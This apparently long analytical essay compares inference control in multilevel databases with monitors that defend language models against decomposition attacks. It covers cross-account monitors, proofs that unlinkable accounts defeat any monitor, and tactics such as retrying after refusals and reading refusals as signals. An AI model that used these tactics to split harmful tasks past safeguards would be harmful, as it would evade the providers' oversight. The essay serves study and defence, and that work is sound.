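The monitors with memory keep up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests from a history of 10 to 400 requests. This works better than keeping only the latest requests, because an early warning sign stays in memory. But false alarms still rose considerably when only a small share of a user's requests were harmful.

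Even a much better monitor would produce many false alarms, because attackers are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 80 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, which would be better than any monitor in the table. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker, then among a million users it would catch 80 attackers and flag about 10,000 innocent people.

Another 2025 paper, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, proposed "lightweight sequential monitors". A small model follows one conversation and judges each new request along with the ones before it. Its size keeps the cost down, and it doesn't need to search for related requests because they are all in the same conversation. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the test set for these monitors contained 4,641 tasks but no unrelated requests from other users. The test therefore leaves out the difficulty of finding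 the pieces of a task among the many requests to a busy service.

In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) consider when a monitor should step in. Their system, TurnGate, also works within a conversation. It is meant to identify the earliest reply that would give the user enough to carry out the harmful task, before the user receives that reply. In the earlier robotics competition example, TurnGate would ideally give a contestant the answers about batteries and torque but withhold the one that completed the design.

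This spares people who ask only one or two of the questions. But the monitor has to judge a reply the model has already drafted. Sun and colleagues point out that a service must either hold the text back, which delays every answer, or start sending it and risk releasing something it can't take back. The contestant also keeps the earlier answers and may find the missing one elsewhere.

### Linking requests from different accounts

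All of these monitors work only if the related requests are in one history. If someone starts a new conversation or uses another account, a monitor has to find the related requests before it can assess them. An ordinary search by meaning does this badly, because questions about battery chemistry and motor torque look unrelated. Liao and colleagues trained a small model to retrieve requests that serve the same hidden purpose, and a classifier then assesses the new request together with the retrieved ones. The retrieval model has only 22 million parameters, but it found related requests better than much larger general-purpose models did.

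TwinGate ignores accounts altogether. It turns each request into a vector, a list of numbers, using a model trained to place pieces of the same harmful task close together and harmless requests further away. If *z* is the vector for a new request and *z*ⱼ is the vector for an earlier one, TwinGate blocks the new request when

max over *j* of (*z* · *z*ⱼ) > *τ*,

where *τ* is a threshold that the service chooses. The first piece of a task usually gets through, because there is nothing earlier for it to match. A second model, without the special training, recognises requests that nearly repeat an earlier one and gives them the same decision as before. This is meant to reduce false alarms on common questions.

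The researchers built a dataset of more than 3.6 million requests, including pieces of 8,681 harmful tasks. TwinGate blocked at least one piece in more than 76 per cent of the harmful tasks that were not in its training data, while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.2 per cent of harmless requests. In a smaller test, the first block came at the 2.65th piece on average, so an attacker typically got one or two answers first. Requiring three matching earlier requests instead of one cut the share of tasks caught from 77 to 51 per cent.

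An error rate of 0.2 per cent would still mean up to 20,000 wrong refusals a day for a service that receives ten million requests daily. A larger problem is that the harmless requests used for comparison came from general collections of questions and instructions, so few of them would have asked for the same thing as an attacker. The low error rate is therefore little evidence of how often a monitor would wrongly refuse the people it is most likely to confuse with attackers.

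Several of the researchers behind the 2025 benchmark later built a monitor that groups activity across accounts, described in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). An ordinary monitor first gives every request a suspicion score. The system then places the request in a cluster with similar requests from other users. When a cluster contains enough suspicious activity, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether they look like one attack.

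The researchers hid 50 attacks on cybersecurity exercises in simulated traffic. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught between 81 and 87 per cent of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4 to 3.1 per cent of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor, without memory of earlier requests, caught 75 per cent at a similar error rate. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and an error rate of 1.5 per cent, the new monitor caught 66 per cent of attacks and the ordinary one caught 55 per cent. The new monitor also caught attacks earlier. It added little delay to about 99 per cent of requests, because few requests needed the language model's review.

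This is an improvement, but the advantage had already narrowed at 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the ratio on a popular service is probably far higher. Brown and colleagues say their monitor does not solve the problem. It helps when the pieces of an attack are similar enough to end up in the same cluster and there isn't too much other traffic.

### Three accounts and two possible worlds

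In August 2026 a team led by Sun, who also led the work on TwinGate, asked what any monitor could achieve against accounts that the service can't link. Suppose a harmful task needs three pieces of software, A, B and C, and three accounts each ask for a different one. One person might control all three accounts and combine the answers, or the accounts might belong to three strangers who each want one piece for an ordinary reason.

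The requests, accounts and times are the same in both worlds, so the service's records are identical, and any monitor that relies on them must treat the requests alike. If it refuses the request for C, it stops an attack in the first world and turns away an innocent stranger in the second.

A cleverer monitor doesn't help, because anything it calculates from identical records will be the same in both worlds. That includes suspicion scores, summaries, draft answers and the internal workings of the model. The two worlds differ in who ends up with the answers, and that happens outside the service.

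Sun and colleagues then consider an ideal monitor that has the full history of requests, unlimited computing power, a correct list of the accounts the service can link, and exact knowledge of which piece of software each request would provide. Any limit on this monitor also applies to a real monitor with the same records or fewer.

### One attempt

The first proof assumes that the attacker asks for each piece once and gives up if the service refuses. It also assumes that some ordinary users ask for the same pieces, and that nothing in the records shows which request is the attacker's.

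Suppose that 10 ordinary users ask for A, 20 for B and 40 for C. The service can stop the attack by denying the attacker any one of these pieces. Refusing every request for A turns away the fewest ordinary users, 10. If the service instead tossed a coin and refused requests for A only on heads, it would stop the attack half the time and turn away five ordinary users on average.

No monitor can do better than this. If *W* is the average number of ordinary requests that the service wrongly refuses, and *D* is the number it would have to refuse to be sure of stopping the attack, then

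lowest possible attack success rate = 1 − *W*/*D*,

or zero if *W* is larger than *D*. In the example *D* is 10. If the service may wrongly refuse only 1 per cent of the 70 ordinary requests, *W* is 0.7 and the attack succeeds at least 93 per cent of the time.

For several harmful tasks that share no pieces, *D* is the sum of the smallest values for each task. When tasks overlap, refusing a shared piece can disrupt several attacks, which helps the service.

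### How ordinary users' accounts decide the outcome

The attacker's request may stand out if ordinary users behave differently from the attacker. Suppose everyone who normally asks for A has a long-standing account, while the attacker has a new one. The service can refuse requests for A from new accounts and keep serving its regular customers. If ordinary users also use new accounts to ask for A, the service will refuse them too.

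Sun and colleagues used 11,393 harmless requests for the pieces of 91 harmful tasks to calculate what share of harmless requests an ideal monitor would have to refuse in order to stop every attack. The share was about 0.8 per cent when the harmless requests for each piece came from a stable, recognisable group, and 17.5 per cent when each ordinary user had a new account.

They also tried many random arrangements between these extremes. When wrong refusals were limited to 1 per cent, a rule against new accounts let through 80 per cent of attacks in the median arrangement and 36 to 91 per cent across the middle 90 per cent of arrangements.

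The outcome therefore depends heavily on how many ordinary users the provider can recognise, which outsiders don't know. A company that sells to a few thousand businesses may recognise most of its customers, but the provider of a free chatbot that requires no login recognises hardly any of its users.

### Trying again after a refusal

An attacker who can try again after a refusal has a much better chance. Let *R* be the number of attempts allowed for each piece, *β* the share of ordinary requests that the service is willing to refuse wrongly, and *d* the share it would have to refuse to stop every attack if nobody could retry. The lowest possible success rate becomes

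1 − *β* / (*d* × (*R* − (*R* − 1)*β*)),

or zero if this is negative. When *β* is small, this is close to 1 − *β*/(*dR*), so sixteen attempts leave roughly a sixteenth of the protection that the same limit would buy against one.

In the favourable case, where *d* is about 0.8 per cent, a limit of 1 per cent stops every attack on the first attempt. At least 37 per cent of attacks succeed with two attempts, and at least 92 per cent with sixteen. In the random arrangements, the median rose from 80 per cent with one attempt to 99 per cent with sixteen.

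Part of this increase comes from counting every refusal of an ordinary user toward the limit on mistakes, including repeat refusals of the same user. If the limit applied instead to the share of ordinary users who never get an answer, the formula would no longer depend on the number of attempts. But the service would then have to keep refusing the same ordinary users however often they asked.

Refusals also leak information, as they did in statistical databases. The attacker can see whether each request got through, but the service can't tell whether a request it refused came from an attacker or an unrelated user. In simulations, an attacker who used the service's decisions succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time, compared with 47.2 per cent for one who didn't.

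### The test on 91 tasks

The proofs describe an ideal monitor, so Sun and colleagues also tested real ones. They used 91 synthetic programming tasks, each with a forbidden purpose, and ran them only in a closed test environment. Completing all the tasks takes 365 separate functions, pieces of software that each do one job.

The researchers generated at least ten harmless requests for every function, 11,393 in total, and checked that the answers passed the same automatic tests as the attacker's. They also used 1.5 million unrelated requests, mostly from a public collection of chatbot conversations.

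A monitor was allowed to wrongly refuse at most 1 per cent of the harmless requests for the same functions and 0.5 per cent of the unrelated ones. The researchers compared ten policies: no defence, eight defences that a service could use, and one with privileged information about which function each request provides. Each either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded a limit.

The table gives some of the results for attackers with one attempt, on groups of tasks the researchers had set aside for the final test.

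| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests for the same functions refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Version of Brown and colleagues' clustering | 100% | 0% |
| Judging a running summary with each new request | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Matching requests to a list of functions | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Privileged monitor with one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% |

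The difficulty is clearest with the privileged monitor, which has exact information about the function each request would provide. When it keeps one record for all users, it stops every attack but refuses more than a fifth of the harmless requests, because it treats requests from unrelated users as parts of one task. When it keeps a separate record for each account, it refuses no harmless requests, but every attack that uses a new account for each piece succeeds. Database designers faced the same choice between a shared count, which locked out ordinary users, and separate counts, which missed collusion.

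The researchers also tested the defences on 11 groups of tasks unlike those used in setup. The running-summary method let through only 2.5 per cent of attacks but refused 65 per cent of the harmless requests. Policies that stayed within both limits let through at least 99 per cent of attacks on the first attempt and all of them by the second.

The results for particular defences deserve some caution. Four of the monitors read only the first 400 characters of each request, and in most of the harmless requests the actual question began after that point. The researchers used TwinGate without retraining it, although it had been trained on a different kind of task. At settings that met the 1 per cent limit, it either blocked nothing or refused 43 to 63 per cent of unrelated requests, but a retrained version might do better. The argument from the two worlds doesn't depend on how well any of these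 defences performed.

That argument depends on the attacker having accounts that the service can't link, and on ordinary users wanting the same functions. When there was only one harmless request for each of the attacker's, the running-summary method cut the attackers' success rate to 40 per cent on the first attempt, though the rate rose to 84 per cent by the fifth. Many people ask for help with ordinary programming, but a service could presumably refuse nearly everyone who asked about a rare laboratory technique and inconvenience few people.

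The researchers also had to invent how ordinary users were spread across accounts, because public collections of conversations don't show which accounts belong to the same person or who combines answers elsewhere. The study therefore can't show how often such attacks would succeed against a real service. Other researchers can check the proofs, but the experimental figures should count as provisional until another group repeats them.

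### Identity, cost and control over answers

If a service can't tell the two worlds apart using its records, it needs either more information or some control over what people can do with the answers. Sun and colleagues suggest several possibilities but did not test them.

If a service could reliably identify its users, it could put all of one person's requests in a single history. The monitors from the easier setting could then work as intended, though they would still raise false alarms. Identifying users would not stop several real people from sharing answers, the form of collusion that databases never managed to prevent.

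Charging for new accounts would make repeated attempts more expensive. An attacker who needed 80 accounts at $50 each would pay $4,000. That might deter a teenager, but it would matter little to a government agency. Every honest new user would also have to pay $50. A service could instead limit how quickly new accounts can make requests, or give more access to accounts with a good record.

Brown and colleagues point out that opening many accounts already takes effort, since each may need its own payment method, and that switching between them may look unusual. They also note that banks in the United States and Europe must verify their customers' identities. A developer could therefore in future use payment details to learn who is behind an account without checking documents itself. But this works less well for accounts that are free or paid for with stolen cards.

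Controlling how people use answers differs most from the other proposals. A service could run a program for the user inside a closed environment instead of handing over the code, or let a model use certain tools only on systems the user has permission to test. Someone who received A, B and C in separate environments then couldn't combine them. This could suit software agents, but a service that answers a chemistry question can't control what the reader does with the knowledge.

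### What developers do

The main developers already monitor accounts as well as single requests. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic connected evidence from separate sessions and banned the accounts involved. Brown and colleagues take this as evidence that action against accounts is feasible, although Anthropic did not say how the attackers divided their work between accounts.

Anthropic has also described a system called Clio, which groups large numbers of conversations by subject and can reveal coordinated abuse that no single conversation would show. Brown and colleagues note that Anthropic published no figures on how well Clio detects such abuse.

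Some developers also ask for proof of identity. In April 2025 OpenAI said that organisations might need to verify themselves with a government-issued document to use its most advanced models through its programming interface. One document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which limits new accounts in practice. In February 2026 the company introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified users more help with security work.

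Verified access also reduces wrong refusals, because a security firm that has proved its identity can get help that the service refuses to strangers. But people without an accepted document, or in countries that a scheme doesn't cover, lose access to that help. An independent researcher may find it harder to qualify than an employee of a large company.

No developer can see what people ask its competitors' models, so someone could get A from one company and B from another. But in March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also publish reports on misuse they have found.

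Warnings of this kind can help another company recognise a known group, but they would not reveal five harmless-looking questions. To find those, companies would have to compare ordinary users' requests with each other, which would be much more intrusive than sharing the details of a banned account.

Even within one company, a monitor that links accounts has to store and compare what large numbers of innocent people ask, including questions about their health, legal problems and work. TwinGate keeps a numerical record of every request, though it needs no names or account numbers. In Brown and colleagues' system, a language model reads suspicious requests from several users side by side, and some of those users will have done nothing wrong.

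Deleting records sooner protects these people, but it also helps anyone who collects the pieces slowly, as with query histories in databases. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept the logs it used to detect API abuse for up to 30 days.

Researchers have proposed credentials that would let people prove they hold only one account without revealing who they are, and Sun and colleagues include these among their possible remedies. The credentials would let a service group a person's requests without knowing the person's name, though the requests might still reveal it.

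## Where does the comparison between databases and language models hold?

Databases and language models can both reveal harmful information through answers that each follow the rules. They differ more in what their owners are protecting and how much those owners know about the people asking.

| | Multilevel database | Public language model |
|---|---|---|
| What is protected | Particular facts about an organisation | No fixed set of facts; the aim is to withhold help with harmful tasks |
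| Who defines it | The owner of the data | The developer, within the law |
| Who the users are | Named staff with clearances | Almost anyone, sometimes with several accounts |
| What they already know | Partly unknown to the owner | Mostly unknown to the developer |
| Who else holds the information | Often nobody outside the organisation | Often libraries, websites and rival models |
| Who does the reasoning | The user | The user or a model, which may also act on the result |
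| What a wrong refusal costs | A colleague's time, until someone corrects it | Help for a stranger, who may go elsewhere or go without |

Some language models work inside companies and armed forces, with confidential records and known staff. Those are much closer to the database column.

### How the harm arises

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish "security adversaries", who try to make a model produce a forbidden output, from "inferential adversaries", who try to learn something forbidden from permitted outputs. Database researchers made almost the same distinction between direct disclosure, which resembles a jailbreak, and inference, which resembles a decomposition attack.

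In both settings, a single limit on answers is hard to set because people have different outside knowledge. In the robotics competition, a contestant who has built robots before may need only the torque figure, so a limit of three answers per person would be too generous. The same limit would be pointless for a beginner, who may fail even with every answer.

Collusion is a problem for language models as well as databases. Sun and colleagues use "linkable group" for requests that a service can connect to one another, and "access coalition" for whoever can pool the answers. Four clerks who each copy 300 telephone entries form four linkable groups but one access coalition. The clerks have to trust each other, and any of them might report the others. One person with four accounts doesn't run that risk, so collusion is probably easier to arrange against a public language model than it was against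 a database.

### Agents that each hold part of the records

The inference and aggregation problem recurs almost unchanged when an organisation divides its records among several agents, which are language-model programs that carry out tasks with some independence. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025), each agent has one table, such as customers' names, their purchases or their insurance claims. Tables that are not sensitive individually might together show that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and may be worried about his heart.

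*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in such systems, calls this "composition" because it takes at least two answers, and uses "inference" only for a deduction from a single answer. Database researchers used "inference" for both.

Patil and colleagues ran 119 scenarios, including some where combining the tables revealed something sensitive and others where it served a harmless purpose. They gave the questioner, another language model, a correct plan, so the results are closer to the most that could leak than to what a typical questioner would find.

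| What the agents could use | Qwen3-32B: sensitive cases blocked | Qwen3-32B: harmless cases completed | GPT-5: sensitive cases blocked | GPT-5: harmless cases completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own table only | 31.1% | 68.9% | 70.5% | 63.6% |
| A list of sensitive combinations | 35.8% | 76.4% | 75.9% | 64.4% |
| The list and earlier queries | 29.8% | 64.4% | 92.1% | 64.0% |
| The list, earlier queries and an estimate of what the questioner knows | 88.8% | 57.1% | 94.2% | 61.6% |
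| The list and a shared history, with any agent able to refuse | 86.5% | 70.2% | 88.0% | 66.3% |

A database program with the list and the history could apply the rule exactly. Qwen3-32B blocked no more with both than with neither. GPT-5 used them much more effectively and completed about as many harmless tasks as before.

All of these defences relied on a language model's judgement. An ordinary program could probably have done better at detecting combinations that someone had already listed. The organisation could also have kept the sensitive link in a restricted table, as database designers did for names and salaries. The old methods apply most directly in this case because the secrets are known and the data is in tables.

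A shared history still left a trade-off between secrecy and usefulness. The most successful combination of model and defence, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a shared history, blocked the sensitive request and completed the matching harmless one in only 61.8 per cent of pairs. Some harmless tasks would have failed anyway, since around a third failed even with the weakest defence. The scenarios also had a single questioner, so they don't show how well shared histories would work when requests come from several accounts.

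### Measuring and limiting what a model leaks

Glukhov and colleagues first released their paper in 2024, and it contains the closest formal equivalent of the older work. They start from a question whose answer an attacker should not learn. Let *p* be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before using the model, and *p*′ the probability afterwards. The "impermissible information leakage" is

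*p*′ × log(*p*′ / *p*).

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits.

| Belief in the correct answer before | Belief afterwards | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.03 bits |
| 10% | 90% | 2.85 bits |
| 25% | 90% | 1.66 bits |
| 25% | 10% | −0.13 bits |

In the top two rows the attacker's belief rises ninefold, but an attacker at 0.9 per cent still has almost no idea of the answer. The measure accounts for this by multiplying by the final belief. It also excludes any confidence the attacker gains in a wrong answer, so a convincing cover story counts as no leak. Denning and Morgenstern's INFER, by contrast, counted any fall in uncertainty.

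Glukhov and colleagues had small models use permitted answers from larger, safeguarded models to improve their guesses on 744 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that safety filters had flagged. On average, the small models gained more information this way than with a common automated jailbreak. Comparing the attacker's beliefs before and after the attack is better evidence than counting refusals, because it accounts for what the attacker already knew. But experts had not judged the questions explicitly dangerous, and the study compared the method with only one jailbreak.

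They then define a safeguard that limits the expected leakage from any single answer to *ε*. Over *k* answers, the total is at most

*kε* + *D*,

where *D* measures how far the answers depend on each other once the forbidden answer is fixed. If *D* is 0, leakage simply adds up, much as privacy loss does in differential privacy. At 0.01 bits per answer, 200 answers could leak 2 bits, enough to pick out one of four equally likely possibilities.

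*D* can be the larger part. In the earlier example, two couriers each toss a coin to choose a city. Knowing one destination gives no information about whether they are in the same city, so *ε* is 0. Knowing both destinations gives the answer, which is a full bit, and all of it comes from *D*. A limit on single answers therefore protects least when the pieces are harmless alone but revealing together, which is the case that matters most for a decomposition attack.

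The paper also puts a ceiling on how useful such a safeguard lets a model be. For an ordinary user with a question of their own,

information gained ≤ *ε* + *H* + *L*.

*H* is how uncertain someone who knew the forbidden answer would still be about the user's question. *L* is how much the reply supports permissible answers to the forbidden question. The forbidden question and attacker that make *H* + *L* smallest determine the ceiling.

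Suppose the forbidden answer is a complete robot design, and anyone who has the design also knows the motor's torque. *H* is then 0 for a cyclist who asks about torque, and if *L* is small too, the cyclist can learn hardly more than *ε*. A question about the history of cycling has a large *H*, because a robot design contains no information about it, so this forbidden question barely restricts the reply. As a developer adds more forbidden questions, tight limits on what users can learn are likely to apply to more ordinary questions.

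### Noise and budgets without a dataset

Glukhov and colleagues hope their approach will change AI safety as differential privacy changed the study of privacy. They propose random answers, similar to Warner's survey method, as one way to limit leakage. Random errors average out in counts of large groups, but they can't be averaged out of a single drug dose or line of code.

Suppose a model gives a false answer one time in five. Someone who needs five correct answers has a 33 per cent chance of getting them all on the first try. But if they can test each answer and ask again, they need an average of 1.25 attempts per correct answer. The people most at risk are honest users who can't check, such as someone asking whether two medicines are safe together. If the model refused at random instead, they would at least know they hadn't received an answer.

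A leakage budget is also harder to define for a language model than for a database. Differential privacy limits the effect of one person's record, but a language model that explains chemistry has no corresponding record. Glukhov and colleagues' limit applies only to the forbidden questions and possible attacker beliefs that the developer specifies, so the developer has to guess what attackers know. Differential privacy doesn't require this guess. Allowing for more possible beliefs makes the limit safer but harder to meet.

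Language models also present the choice that databases did between keeping a separate count for each user and one shared count for all users. A shared budget of 2 bits could run out after 200 answers on a subject. The model would then have to stop discussing that subject with anyone, even though the same material might be in a textbook.

These objections are much weaker when a model answers questions about a fixed set of confidential records. A hospital could let staff ask a model for patient totals and have an ordinary program add noise and track the privacy budget. Even without the guarantee, researchers can use the measure of leakage to compare safeguards on questions with known answers.

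### What is there to protect, and who decides?

A database owner could in principle list every HIGH fact, and a tool such as DISSECT could then search a limited number of tables for ways to infer them. A general language model can answer questions on almost any subject and has no tables or labels to search. Even Sun and colleagues' proofs about an ideal monitor start with a finite list of protected tasks, which a developer would have to write.

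This contrast slightly overstates how clearly database owners defined what they wanted to protect. The guides that Ashby read were often too vague to use for labeling records, and the agency with the telephone book had not said what it was hiding. A developer that sets out to withhold help with chemical weapons has arguably stated its purpose more clearly.

The US military still has trouble classifying its own documents correctly. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* describes an October 2026 order to try out AI tools for classifying and declassifying documents. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications. According to an earlier Air Force notice, hundreds of officials with authority to classify information relied on outdated programs, which contributed to high error rates and frequent overclassification. If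 the pilot succeeds, the department will have one digital reference for all its original classification decisions. That could make labels more consistent, but an official would still have to recognise that a combination of information is dangerous before the tool could look it up.

AI tools can also produce combinations that no official has considered. The Mack Institute at the Wharton business school gives the example of a satellite image of a field, which may not need classification on its own. Combined with the date, time, location and the satellite's orbit, it may become highly classified. A program that fetches all of these to answer one question creates the compilation itself, perhaps without the user intending it. But the finished answer passes through the owner's system, where a program can check it, as LOCK Data Views was meant to do.

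### Insiders and strangers

Ashby and colleagues point out that the main threat to a multilevel database was an insider, whereas operations security deals with outsiders. In this respect, a public language model is closer to operations security. Its developer usually can't ask whether a user needs an answer for their job, as the holder of a classified paper document was supposed to do before letting someone read it. An insider could also lose a job or go to prison, while an anonymous account holder may lose only the account.

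When language models run on classified networks, the insider is again the main concern. One way to use a model there is to keep the documents in a separate store and retrieve the relevant ones for each question. According to The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*, Brian Raymond, who runs the data company Unstructured, believes this keeps access controls strict because analysts can retrieve only what their job allows. This is the same check that a reference monitor makes, so it can stop direct disclosure but not the inference of restricted information from documents the analyst is allowed to read.

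Training a model on the documents would remove even that protection. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, US officials were discussing this in early 2026, with a trial on unclassified data first. myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο* reports a warning from Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, that a trained model might reveal something like an agent's name to military users without the right clearance. A model mixes what it learns from many documents, so the labels those documents can carry in a store no longer keep their contents apart. Separating HIGH from LOW is an older and more basic problem than inference, and the organisation would need another way to do it unless everyone who uses the model is cleared for everything in the training data.

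### When the information is already public

In July 2026, the Pentagon restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports on weapons testing, according to the Straits Times article *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Readers now need a military access card, which requires an FBI background check. The Pentagon justified the restriction by aggregation, saying that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles".

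The concern has a long history. The research group FAS reported that in 2008 the US Navy told its officials to consider classification by compilation because of the volume of data on its networks. AI makes the concern more plausible, since a program can read 25 annual reports far faster than an analyst. But the reports had been on a public website for years, and the watchdog group POGO has preserved copies. A foreign intelligence service that wanted them has presumably done the same. The restriction will have more effect on future reports, and its most certain effect on the old ones is to make them harder for the public to find.

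A refusal by a language model can be just as ineffective. If a motor's torque is in the manufacturer's catalogue, or another company's model will give it, a refusal only delays the contestant by a few minutes. Database owners sometimes had this problem too, but they could at least hope that a secret link couldn't be found anywhere else.

Refusals can still be useful when the facts are public. Finding, checking and explaining scattered facts takes work, and a model that does it may help someone who would otherwise have given up. In tests by Jones and colleagues, a strong model greatly improved the results of some weaker ones, which suggests that rival models are not always good substitutes. A developer therefore needs to measure uplift, which the owner of a secret fact had less need to do.

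### Who does the reasoning?

Database researchers assumed that a person would draw the forbidden conclusion, and some of their shortcuts depended on people's limits. For example, they might ignore long paths through the tables or accept inference channels that required knowledge a user was unlikely to have. Neither shortcut is safe if the user has a model that can follow long chains of reasoning and supply a great deal of information about construction equipment, military cargo and pay scales.

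This strengthens the old warning about outside knowledge, but it can also help defenders. A database owner could never observe a deduction in someone's notes, but a developer has a chance to recognise the result and refuse if an attacker asks the safeguarded model to combine the pieces. An attacker can avoid this by using an unrestricted model for the last step, as Jones and colleagues' attackers did. The protection then depends on how capable that model is.

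The comparison is weakest for language-model agents that take actions as well as provide information. A multilevel database failed when an unauthorised person learned a secret. An agent can break into a computer or send a fraudulent email without its user learning anything new, and several agents could each do part of the work. Measuring the user's beliefs before and after would not detect this harm. The service may be able to prevent a break-in by checking whether the user has permission to test that computer, which is ordinary access control and requires no theory of inference.

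### The cost of refusing the wrong person

When a database wrongly denied a clerk access, the clerk could go to a security officer who knew the organisation and could grant it. A language-model developer has many more users, knows less about each of them, and may never learn that a refusal was wrong. A person who is wrongly refused help with a medical or security problem may go without it.

Withholding information can itself be dangerous, as with the weapons reports. In a letter, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) argues that public reports help ensure that critical defects are fixed before they injure or kill service members. The Pentagon fears that adversaries will exploit the same defects. Both concerns could be right, and counting the reports someone has read would not help to choose between them.

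Wrongly allowing a request can be worse than wrongly refusing one. Anyone who treats every split task as a leak of secrets will tend to refuse when in doubt, because a leaked secret can't be taken back. That makes sense for help with a chemical weapon, if the help isn't available elsewhere. For most programming questions, an attacker gains little and many other people want the same answer, so the developer has much less reason to accept wrong refusals.
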